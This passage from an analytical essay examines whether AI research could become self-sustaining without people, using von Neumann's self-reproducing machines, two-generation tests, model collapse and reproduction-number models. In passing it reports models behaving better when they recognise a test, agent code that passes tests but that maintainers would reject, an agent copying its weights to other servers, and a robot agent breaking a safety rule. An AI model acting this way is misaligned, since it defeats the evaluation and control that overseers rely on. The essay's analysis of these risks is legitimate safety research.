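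Importing a few per cent may be sensible, but it limits how fast the number of factories can grow. Suppose that 5% of each new 100-ton factory has to come from Earth, and that rockets can deliver 100 tons a year. That is enough for twenty new factories a year, however many are already on the Moon. Starting from one factory, the number can double every year for five years, to 32. Doubling again in the sixth year would take 32 new factories, so from then on the number can grow by only twenty a year, and it stops growing if the rockets stop. A factory that made the last 5% itself would not have this limit.

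The percentage can also be misleading, because it depends on what one counts. A factory that makes 99.9% of its own mass but no computer chips has nothing to control its robots. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a stricter standard, under which a self-replicating factory must make all of its components and every tool needed to make them.

The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer designed to make parts for more RepRaps, falls well short of that standard. It prints many of its own plastic parts, but its builders buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, and a person assembles it. The share of its parts that it makes looks large if one counts only structural parts and much smaller if one counts every component on the circuit board, but by either count it cannot produce another RepRap from a supply of plastic without help.

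A factory can also depend on people for control even when machines do the physical work. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced in 1980, where industrial robots were to make other industrial robots. The company expected to employ less than a tenth of the usual workforce, but the plant would still need about 100 supervisors in its first year, and without them it would not have closure.

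### Copying, equalling and improving

The claim that an AI system can "reproduce" may refer to any of three acts, and each requires something different.

An AI agent can reproduce by copying its weights to another server and starting them there. Weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. They are stored in a file, and copying the file takes almost no computation compared with training. The agent reproduces much as a virus does, because it relies on a server that someone else built. The copy can do the same again, so the process is closed if the food set includes servers, power and the software that runs models. But all the copies are equally capable, and none of them needs to be able to train a model.

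For training an equal model, the description is the recipe for making the weights, including the training code, data and settings. A removal test distinguishes this ability from copying. If every copy of the weights were deleted, people or machines that can carry out the recipe could still make an equivalent model, but a system that can only copy could not.

Training a better model that can then do the same requires a change to the training recipe and a reliable way to tell whether the change helped. The new model must also be at least as good as its predecessor at finding further changes. A model that scores higher on exams but is worse at research is like an offspring of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine with a damaged constructor and a better D, the part not needed for reproduction.

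Yudkowsky's optimising compiler shows that a system can produce a successor as good as itself without being able to produce a better one. The compiler can speed itself up only once. After that, it can still compile its own source code into a working compiler, but the new compiler is no better than the old one.

For the two kinds of training, von Neumann's components correspond roughly to the following parts of AI R&D.

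| Component | In a cell | In AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Description | DNA | Code, data, settings, tests and written procedures |
| Constructor | Ribosomes and the machinery around them | The training cluster, and the staff and AI agents who operate it |
| Copier | The enzyme that duplicates DNA | Ordinary file copying |
| Controller | Molecules that switch genes on and off | Whoever or whatever decides when to train, test and release |
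| Source of changes | Random mutation | Researchers and AI models |

Von Neumann had to design the copier with care, but for AI it is the easy part, because it only has to copy files. The description is harder, because much of what a laboratory's staff know may not be in any file. An experienced engineer may recognise from the shape of a curve that a training run is about to fail, or remember why the team gave up on a method two years ago. This knowledge reaches the next model's development only because the same people are still there or have taught others. If AI agents are to take over, someone has to write the knowledge down, or the agents have to rediscover it by experiment.

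Each offspring of von Neumann's automaton has its own constructor, but a new AI model inherits its predecessor's, which consists of the company's cluster, staff and tools. This arrangement is complete if the cluster and staff are in the food set. If the food set contains only raw materials, the successor must come with a way to replace worn-out chips, and the network must include chip factories and everything that supplies them.

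Improvements pass to the next generation only if they reach the description. Suppose an AI agent finds a better way to run experiments and keeps a note of it for the rest of its task. The agent works better, but its successor gains nothing unless the note gets into the training data, code or written procedures. Leaving it out is like improving D without changing the tape.

### Why making an equal does not guarantee improvement

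Suppose that people build an AI with human-level intelligence. Because they managed it, the AI could presumably build another at the same level. Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI* that this doesn't mean either the people or the AI could keep improving such systems without limit. Human-level intelligence might be just enough to build another system at the same level.

Hall also distinguishes speed from ability. At the rate computers were then improving, the same human-level program would run a thousand times as fast after ten years. It could write a book in two or three hours, but might still be unable to form any idea it couldn't form at the slower speed. Hall compares this to chimpanzees, saying they would never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they worked.

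Hall nevertheless thinks that unlimited improvement is possible. The argument he finds most compelling is that the scientific community is not bound by its members' short lives and limited memories, and has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole system is limited to what one mind can do. But scientists also learn from experiments, so a community of machines would need laboratories, chips and time as well as intelligence. Even if there is no limit to what it can learn, each discovery may take longer than the one before.

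### Training models on the output of models

Models already generate some of the data that trains other models. If each new model learned only from text written by the one before, rare material would tend to disappear. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents a model writes, and its successor trains on 1,000 of those documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and in that case no later model in the chain could recover it.

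Experiments have found this kind of loss, which researchers call model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text from the one before, and the models got worse over the generations. This resembles von Neumann's degenerative regime, since each model is a poorer version of its parent. If this resemblance showed that today's systems are below his threshold, it would mean that a loop of such systems would degrade whatever its operators did.

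The evidence suggests that the decline in models trained on other models' output comes from the training data rather than the models' simplicity. When Shumailov's group kept a tenth of the original human text in each round of training, most of the loss in quality disappeared. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, added each model's output to the existing data instead of replacing the old data, and found that quality no longer fell steadily. Both experiments changed the training data without making the models more complex. If the models had been below von Neumann's complexity threshold, keeping old data should not have helped.

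Von Neumann's design suggests why keeping the old data helps. His self-reproducing machine copies its description exactly and passes it on. A model that learns only from its parent's text has to infer the description from an always incomplete sample of the parent's behaviour. A laboratory that keeps the original data can pass it on exactly, as the machine does with its description.

A model can also learn from its own output if something else checks that output. Post-training on problems with checkable answers works this way, by selecting answers that are better than the model's usual work. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the checker identifies that attempt, its successor can learn to solve the problem regularly. In research from 2024 to 2026, the largest demonstrated gains came from formal checkers, such as programs that verify proofs, and the smallest came from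 models that judged their own work.

Model collapse is therefore better evidence of an incomplete loop than of a threshold. The loop lacks either the original data or a reliable check, and the decline stops when someone supplies what is missing. Work that no program can check, such as choosing which research question to pursue, remains a problem. If human judgement is the only check on that work, the loop still needs people as part of its food set.

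### The two-generation test

A mule shows why one generation is not enough to establish self-reproduction. A horse and a donkey can produce a healthy, capable animal, but mules are almost always sterile. In the same way, an AI system might train an excellent model that could not train another. The test is whether a successor can produce its own successor with nothing added beyond the food set:

1. State the food set, the act under test (copying, equalling or improving) and a deadline.
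2. Let the original system produce a successor.
3. Take away the original system, along with every person, tool and stock of supplies that is neither in the food set nor part of the successor.
4. Let the successor produce its own successor before the deadline.
5. Check that this second successor is at least as able to produce another as the first was. If the act is improving, each must also be better than the one before.

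The third step matters most, because a successor may depend on its parent in ways nobody has noticed. It might use the older model to grade its work, or rely on an engineer who restarts failed runs without recording the restarts.

A test should cover at least two generations, but even that can miss some failures. A lunar factory that carried enough microchips for ten copies of itself would pass a two-generation test and fail at the eleventh copy, so testers should also check whether any stock is running down. Two generations may also be too few to reveal a slow decline. If each generation lost 2% of its ability to produce the next, the loss after two generations would be about 4%, which could easily be within measurement error, but after 35 generations half the ability would be gone.

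No company is likely to send its staff away in the middle of a full-sized training run. A cheaper test would have AI agents train a series of small models while people recorded every time they had to step in. A failure would show which outside help the agents still needed. A pass would be weaker evidence, because large runs use thousands of chips and break down in ways that small ones do not.

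## Running both tests on how AI models are built today

Building a frontier model consists of eight processes. People can catalyse all of them, since they built the first large models before AI could help much. It is less clear whether AI can catalyse each one with no person involved, so the last column of the table gives the answer best supported by the evidence as of late 2026.

| Process | Inputs | Output | Possible catalysts | Can AI do it unaided? |
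|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directions | Published research | Research plan | People, perhaps AI | Uncertain |
| Write code | Plan | Code | People or AI | Yes |
| Run experiments | Plan, code, chips, power | Results | People or AI | Yes, given a goal |
| Make data and training environments | Public text, code, chips, power | Training data | People, perhaps AI | Uncertain where no program can check the answers |
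| Train | Results, code, training data, chips, power | Candidate model | People, perhaps AI | Uncertain at full size |
| Evaluate and accept | Candidate model, chips, power | Accepted model | People, perhaps AI | Uncertain |
| Put the model to work in research | Accepted model, code, chips, power | Research AI | People or AI | Probably |
| Obtain chips, power and money | Raw materials, energy | Chips, power, money | People | No |

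A training environment is a practice task for a model, such as a broken program to repair, and a way to score the attempt. "Research AI" means the accepted model at work on AI R&D, with the tools it needs. "Chips" means working chips, so whoever supplies them also repairs them. The inputs don't include money because it only buys chips, power and people's time.

Choosing directions requires only published research. Earlier experiments help, but if the table listed them as a requirement, the network could never start, because the plan and the experiments would each need the other first.

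### Writing code and running experiments

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code the company merged. Claude now writes most of it. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks that staff gave it, up fifty percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success by whether the user had needed to correct the work. Once, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the cluster. In about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days.

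METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Anthropic reports that the time horizon on software tasks was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the longest it could measure without new tasks. The time horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four.

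The model succeeds at half of tasks that take sixteen hours, or two working days, so long projects depend heavily on checking. A project of ten such tasks in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries if nobody checked the work. If something reliably caught each failure so that the model could try again, the project would take about twenty task attempts in total.

In one test of experimental work, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a real training run would speed up by far less than 52 times.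 But the test covers the full cycle of changing the code, running it, timing it and trying again, though people set the goal.

The share of a process that AI performs plays no part in the algorithm, so it is a mistake to treat numbers like these as evidence that the loop is nearly closed, as people often do. If people write only the last 1% of the code, and AI can't write that 1%, the process needs people as much as it did when they wrote everything. AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, but only 11.9% of code changes involve very little human interaction.

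Lines of code are a poor measure of speed as well. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

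Scores on OpenAI's "RSI index" can similarly be misread as the percentage of the loop that is closed. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.9%. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an earlier overview on the same site, reports that the index combines tasks such as debugging research systems and running machine-learning experiments, and that OpenAI has not published the full task list or the weights.

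### Choosing directions

AI agents do well at planning research when someone has already chosen the problem and a way to score the answer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the gap between the score the weak supervisor would achieve alone and the score the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

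People are still better than AI models at judging which research is worth doing. Der Spiegel (2026) notes that people even decide which part of the code an AI should improve. Anthropic is unsure whether today's training methods can produce good research judgement, but suggests that models may eventually acquire it, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

Anthropic found more promising results for smaller decisions. From researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026, it selected 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for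 Mythos Preview. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. An agent that replaced the researcher would face both kinds of moment, so it would avoid bad choices but also lose many good ones.

Agents' judgement may also get worse as a loop runs. *Rehearse* (2026) studies agents that propose a change to training code, run the training, and keep the change if the result improves. As their successes accumulate, these agents become more confident but less reliable in judging what to try next.

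AI R&D might still continue if AI chose the directions. If a good researcher picks a worthwhile idea one time in five and an AI one time in fifty, the AI needs ten times as many experiments, and there may be enough chips and time to run them. Anthropic also argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Whether poor judgement is as bad as none depends on the supply of chips and the deadline, so the entry in the table is "uncertain".

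### Making data, training and accepting the result

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) observes that by the end of 2025, data written by models and models that grade other models' answers were standard in building frontier models. AI needs the least help where a program can check the answers. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts 45 self-improving systems, of which 31 improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an exact answer. The other 14 rely on a more open target, such as a reward from the environment. It is therefore unclear how far AI could supply training data for work that a machine can't check, such as choosing research problems.

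No company has reported a full-sized training run carried out without people. Claude's repair of the crashing training jobs shows that it can do some of the operators' work. According to 虎嗅网, most agents on a test called AI4AI-Bench did not alter the core learning algorithm. That limits how much they can improve the training recipe, but it wouldn't stop them from running it.

Evaluating and accepting a model means deciding whether it is better than the old one and fit to use, and automatic tests can't reliably replace that decision. In March 2026 METR reported on code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Tests of a model's behaviour have a different weakness, which is that a model may behave better when it recognises the test than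 it would elsewhere. In METR's notes that November, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor described how AI investigators had explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake.

People also approve models and code because company rules require it, but approval alone does not make them a required catalyst. If a manager signs every release and has never rejected or changed one, the network would produce the same models without the manager. One can test whether a reviewer matters by replacing the reviewer with automatic approval and checking whether the models get worse.

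Human review still seems to matter for code. METR's result points to this, as does a Der Spiegel report that Anthropic's developers have to check Claude's code line by line because it too often invents something that does not work. Anthropic's own account is more favourable. It says that its staff correct Claude less and less often, and that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website if it had read every change. Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck. If reviewers began approving changes unread to clear the queue, their approval would still be required but would become a formality.

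A loop without people would also need tests that stay useful as the AI improves. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a model. The model itself, GPT-6 Astra, did not change. A search program kept an archive of agents, had them edit promising versions, and tested the results. With a fixed evaluator, the search reached an agent that solved 75.0% of a set of unseen programming tasks, and found no better one in the rest of its run. Alex Iacob says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it".

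The Cambridge team then added an AI code reviewer that evolved alongside the coder, and the best agent solved 82.1%. Each stage of the search used a single reviewer. At the end of a stage, a new reviewer could take over only if it did better on a fixed set of code changes already labeled as accepted or rejected. The program then discarded every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

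The evolving reviewer got past the point where the first search had stalled, but it still relied on those known verdicts. Iacob and colleagues likewise used human decisions as the fixed standard in paper reviewing and proof grading. Like the microchips that a lunar factory brings from Earth, these decisions can be used when no people are present, but the agents cannot add new human verdicts when the work outgrows the old ones. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed benchmark may limit how good an evaluator can become, and they also reward new reviewers for rejecting work that an earlier reviewer had wrongly let through. In one set of experiments that 虎嗅网 describes, verification accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement.

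Published research rarely removes human checks altogether. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 into three groups by who validates each improvement. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, the feedback is automatic, but people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In the third, called a closed loop, the system makes, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers belong to the second group, and closed loops are rare for every kind of improvement. The survey is good evidence about public research, although the papers are a sample and a single person checked the classification. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside Anthropic or OpenAI, because the companies with the most advanced systems publish little about their internal work.

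### Three runs of the algorithm

Public text, including published research, is in the food set for all three runs. The research AI already exists, so the RAF version of the test applies.

The first run supplies people, chips, power and money from outside. The algorithm deletes only the process that obtains chips, because the list contains no raw materials for making them. This deletion does no harm, since the chips are already supplied. The other seven processes have their inputs, and people can catalyse each of them, so AI R&D is closed. It would also be closed if the research AI were unused, like the idle engines in the coal network.

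Deleting the process that puts models to work in research shows what the AI contributes. The remaining six processes would continue more slowly, with people as their catalyst, as people were when Anthropic built the first Claude between 2021 and 2023. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. If the test set a short deadline, some of the work would count as stopped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. People's skills may also fade, since one employee had not written any code for about five months.

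The second run keeps chips, power and money but leaves out people, so AI has to catalyse all seven processes. Either all seven survive or none does. If AI can do everything except accept new models, the algorithm deletes acceptance in the first round. Without an accepted model there is no research AI, which was the only catalyst for the other processes, so the second round deletes them all. The same happens if AI fails at any of the other six, because each makes something that goes into the research AI, directly or indirectly.

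The result therefore depends on four uncertain entries: choosing directions, making data, training at full size, and accepting the new model. If each independently had an 80% chance of being "yes", there would be only a 41% chance that all four were "yes".

The entries also depend on whether AI is making an equal of the current model or a better one. To make an equal, AI could reuse the existing plan, code and data, so only training and acceptance would be in doubt, and acceptance would be easier because the new model could be compared with the old one. All four matter when making a better model.

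For improvement, the best reading of the evidence is that at least one of the four is still "no", and the network collapses. Anthropic can watch its own models at work on all seven processes, and in June 2026 it said that Claude could not yet develop a successor autonomously. In November, Willison (2026) quoted a passage, apparently from the company, that still uses the future tense: Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself". A compute multiplier is a method that trains the same model with less computing. METR's October assessment of Anthropic concerns how much AI speeds up the work, not whether the work needs people.

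This could change soon. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months. But this extrapolates from a trend in software tasks, and skill at those does not guarantee the ability to choose good research directions.

In the third run, the food set contains only public text, raw materials and energy. Only people can now catalyse chipmaking. AI helps to design chips, and 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI improved a combined measure of a chip's power use, speed and size by up to about 14%, but mining, refining, and building and running factories still need large numbers of workers. The food set has no people in it, and money would not help because there would be nobody to pay. The algorithm therefore deletes chipmaking first. Without chips, nothing can run experiments, train a model or put it to work, so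 there is no research AI and the second round deletes the other seven processes.

| Food set, besides public text | What the algorithm deletes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People, chips, power, money | Only the making of chips | Closed |
| Chips, power, money | Either the making of chips alone or everything | Probably not closed at present; four entries decide |
| Raw materials, energy | Everything | Not closed |

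AI R&D would continue without AI's help but, as far as anyone can tell, would stop without people. By the removal tests, it is therefore a case of mutual acceleration as of late 2026.

### How the five levels compare

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026), a roadmap by thirty-five Chinese researchers, grades AI systems by how much they control their own improvement. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the roadmap's five levels, each of which can be compared with what the food set would have to contain.

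| Level | What the AI does | What the food set must contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | People and chips |
| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them | People and chips |
| 3 | Decides what the model learns next | People and chips, unless AI can also train and accept models |
| 4 | Decides how the model adapts after deployment | The same as for level 3 |
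| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | Chips, and also people if their goals, tests or approval are necessary |

A system can therefore reach level 4 while AI R&D is still closed only if the food set includes people. Even at level 5, the network might fail the second run, which removes people, because the roadmap still lets them set objectives, protect the tests, grant resources and veto releases. The network would pass if AI could do those jobs equally well, since people would then be optional catalysts, but it would fail if the goals or tests were worthless without people. No level requires an AI to make its own chips, so even a system at the highest level could fail the third run.

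The roadmap classifies 491 papers, with 75.4% at levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at level 5. Those 29 papers are not examples of AI that builds its successors unaided, because a system can redesign its own method of improvement and still depend on a model that people trained. According to The Rundown AI, sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open problem.

### The two-generation test

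*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes RSI as an AI system that designs and creates a better one, "which in turn designs and creates an even better one, and so on". This description is close to the two-generation test for improving, and the result again depends on the food set.

If the food set includes people and chips, AI companies pass. They have produced one improved model after another, and if an older Claude disappeared, the staff could use the newer one to build the next model. They could also build it without any Claude, though more slowly, so passing shows little about AI.

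If chips are supplied but people are not, the test stops at its second step, because no AI system has yet produced a complete frontier successor by itself. The closest experiments are smaller, and most of them don't change the model. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found 114 studies up to October 2026 that had run an improvement loop and measured the result, and 90 of them use the term RSI for their own loop or system. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that people who build software agents now use the term for loops that improve something outside a frozen model, such as its prompts, tools or memory. It is wrong to call such a loop closed without adding that its food set includes a finished model, because nothing in the loop could replace that model if it were lost.

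In AIDE², one agent rewrites the harness of another and keeps the changes that hold up on hidden tests. In eight days without supervision it found seven successive improvements, and according to 虎嗅网 the gains carried over to tasks it had not seen. But nobody has shown that the improved agents are better at finding the next improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly distinguishes tuning for one task, lasting improvement of a system, and recursive self-improvement. AIDE² clearly achieves lasting improvement of a system.

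Improving the harness has limited value if letting the model reason longer would achieve as much. In the Cambridge experiments, GPT-6 Astra solved 68.8% of tasks with an ordinary harness and little reasoning. Switching to the evolved harness raised that to 82.1%, while keeping the ordinary harness and reasoning at length raised it to 83.0%. Doing both raised it to 85.7%, so the evolved harness added less than three points when the model already reasoned at length. *Dalek* (2026) cites a broader comparison by Wang and colleagues, who gave both approaches the same budget. Automatic changes to the harness did not consistently beat extra computing at the time of use, and their benefits extended only partly to new tasks.

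Self-Rewriting comes closer to producing a successor, because the model edits its own weights, which a harness leaves unchanged. 虎嗅网 reports that a model with 27 billion weights improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7% to 70%. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. But a better score in mathematics does not show that the eighth version edits weights better than the first, and the loop began with a model that people had trained.

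*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment that could detect that skill. Its "improver" is the system that turns past failures into a new training procedure. After learning from some repairs, the improver revises itself twice, once with access to what it learned and once without. The revision made with that knowledge must do better than the other on failures that neither has seen, and must also beat the improver that made it. All versions get the same budget, so a gain can't come merely from a larger one.

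*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tried a comparable step with a simulated robot. The language model controlling the robot was frozen, and the agent could change only the text the model read. It learned lessons that carried over between tasks. When it then changed its own method of improving, one change passed the selection test, but the gain was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The new method also led the robot to touch the table in two test episodes, compared with none under the old method, which broke a safety rule the experimenters had set in advance.

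### Which "self" improves?

Someone might object that it's unclear what these tests apply to, because the "self" in self-improvement could be a file of weights, an agent with its tools, a company, or everyone who contributes to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can involve AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers together, with no single program rewriting itself. On that view, whether AI improves itself depends on what we count as part of the AI.

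The question has a definite answer once someone draws a boundary and lists what crosses it, though the objection is correct that the word alone is not enough to answer the question.

| What counts as the "self" | What comes from outside | Can it make an improved successor? |
|---|---|---|
| A file of weights | Everything else | No; a file does nothing until a computer runs it |
| A model with its harness | The trained model, tests, chips and power | It can improve the harness, but not replace the model |
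| All the AI at a company | Chips, power and money | Probably not yet; the four uncertain entries decide |
| A company with its staff | Chips, power, money and new recruits | Yes |
| Humanity with all its technology | Raw materials and energy | Yes |

Two people who draw different boundaries can give opposite answers and both be right. Someone who says that Anthropic improves itself may mean the company including its staff, while someone who denies it may mean only the company's AI. The third answer is uncertain because nobody yet knows exactly what AI can do without help, but more evidence could settle it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore asks anyone who calls a process autonomous to specify how much people are involved and where.

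The boundary has to stay the same throughout an argument. Evidence that a company with its staff produces better models doesn't show that its AI would do so if the staff left.

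## How to measure whether gains multiply from one model to the next

An AI laboratory that cannot work without people may still be speeding itself up. Suppose a new model raises the productivity of a laboratory's researchers by 10%, and their extra work leads to a successor that raises it by another 12%. The loop needs people at every step, not just chips and power, yet each gain produces a larger one. Finding out whether this happens requires measuring how large a productivity gain each earlier gain produces.

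### The reproduction number

The multiplication factor k in the Chicago pile has a counterpart for research ability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calls this counterpart the reproduction number, a term epidemiologists use for the number of people one infected person infects.

Burtsev measures ability by cost. Take a fixed set of research tasks, a fixed standard of work and fixed prices, and add up what the tasks cost to complete. A 1% gain in ability means that they cost about 1% less. Three quantities determine what such a gain leads to:

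- the research gain, a: the percentage by which a 1% gain in ability would raise the productivity of later research if all of the benefit came through;
- the pass-through, χ: the share of that potential benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the successor;
- the hardening, σ: the percentage by which research becomes less productive when ability rises by 1%, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

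The reproduction number is R = χa / σ.

Suppose a is 1.2, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.8. After a 1% gain in ability, the feedback could add 1.2% to research productivity, but only half of that comes through, so it adds 0.6%. Meanwhile, further progress becomes 0.8% harder. R is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, and research is about 0.2% less productive than before the gain. If faster testing raised the pass-through, χ, to 0.8, the feedback would add 0.96%, R would be 1.2, and research would end up slightly more productive.

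The speed of research does not appear in the formula. Suppose one of two identical laboratories finds an extra trick that puts it slightly ahead. Its lead shrinks because research is harder at the higher level, but while the lead lasts, the better model also speeds up the laboratory's work, which creates new lead. Doubling the pace of all research doubles both the rate at which the old lead fades and the rate at which new lead appears, so the pace cancels out. The table uses the numbers from the first example.

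| | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which a lead fades | 0.8 per year | 1.6 per year |
| Average life of a lead | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| New lead per year from each unit of lead | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| New lead in total from each unit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

More chips, money or staff can therefore double the pace of progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress does not prove that gains multiply. This is exactly true only in Burtsev's simplest model. In a real laboratory, doubling the volume of work might overload the people who check it and lower the pass-through.

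Multiplication can also begin before anyone notices it. When R is just above 1, a small lead grows at a yearly rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ),

where v is the pace of progress and τ is the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. If vσ is 0.8 per year, as at the normal pace in the table, R is 1.05 and the generation time is six months, the lead grows by less than 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Nobody could pick that out of a chart of benchmark scores. Burtsev concludes that a diagnosis needs estimates of the research gain and the hardening over several generations of models, since the slope of a benchmark trend cannot provide them.

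R can also fall back below 1. In one version of the model, a given approach to AI has a limit, X, and the hardening is β / (X − x), where x is the ability reached so far. Suppose β is 2, X is 1 and the feedback, χa, stays at 3. When x is 0, the hardening is 2, so R is 1.5. One third of the way to the limit, the hardening is 3 and R is 1. Halfway there, the hardening is 4 and R is 0.75. Gains would multiply for a while and then die away unless someone found a new approach with a higher limit.

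### Pass-through with people in the loop

Burtsev calls pass-through "operational closure", but it has little to do with whether a network is closed. Suppose a laboratory's staff review every AI-proposed change within a day and accept nine-tenths of the good ones. Its pass-through is high, although the laboratory would stop without its staff. Another laboratory might run without people but use an automatic evaluator that rejects nine-tenths of the good changes. This laboratory is closed on chips and power, but most of its potential gains never reach a successor.

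Taking people out of a loop can raise or lower the pass-through. If good changes were waiting for human review, it will rise. But it will fall if only the reviewers could tell a real improvement from a lucky test score, because the successor will inherit changes that do not help.

### A condition made of three elasticities

Burtsev does not estimate R for any actual laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition and try to estimate the values in it. They state the condition in elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. For example, if 1% more fertiliser gives 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertiliser is 0.3.

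Their loop starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Greater efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and that effort finds further improvements in efficiency. Four elasticities describe the steps:

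- s, the response of new improvements to the efficiency already reached;
- q, the response of new improvements to research effort;
- u, the response of research effort to capability;
- c, the response of capability to efficiency.

Progress in efficiency accelerates with no growth in outside inputs if s + quc is above 1. Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives the condition in its more useful form:

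q / (1 − s) × u × c > 1.

The first factor, q / (1 − s), is the return to research. It is low when good ideas quickly become harder to find, as economists have observed in industries from farming to semiconductors, because s is then well below 1. If we measure ability by the logarithm of efficiency, 1 − s is Burtsev's hardening and quc is the feedback that comes through, so the two conditions depend on the same ratio.

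Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. They use these values:

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year |
| Research effort's response to capability | About 0.09 | Staff reports of a fourfold gain in productivity, spread over 16 ECI points |
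| Capability's response to efficiency | 6.5 | ECI has risen about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute |

A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. If each point raises research effort by 9%, effort rises by about 0.59%. With a return to research of 1, efficiency then rises by a further 0.59%. The strength of the loop is therefore about 0.6, so a gain dies away after a few rounds.

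A strength of 1 would require each point to add 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The estimate of 9% per point comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released the older model alongside Claude Code, when studies disagreed on whether AI helped programmers at all. In the poll about Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported a fourfold gain. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, because the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09.

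### How far to trust 0.6

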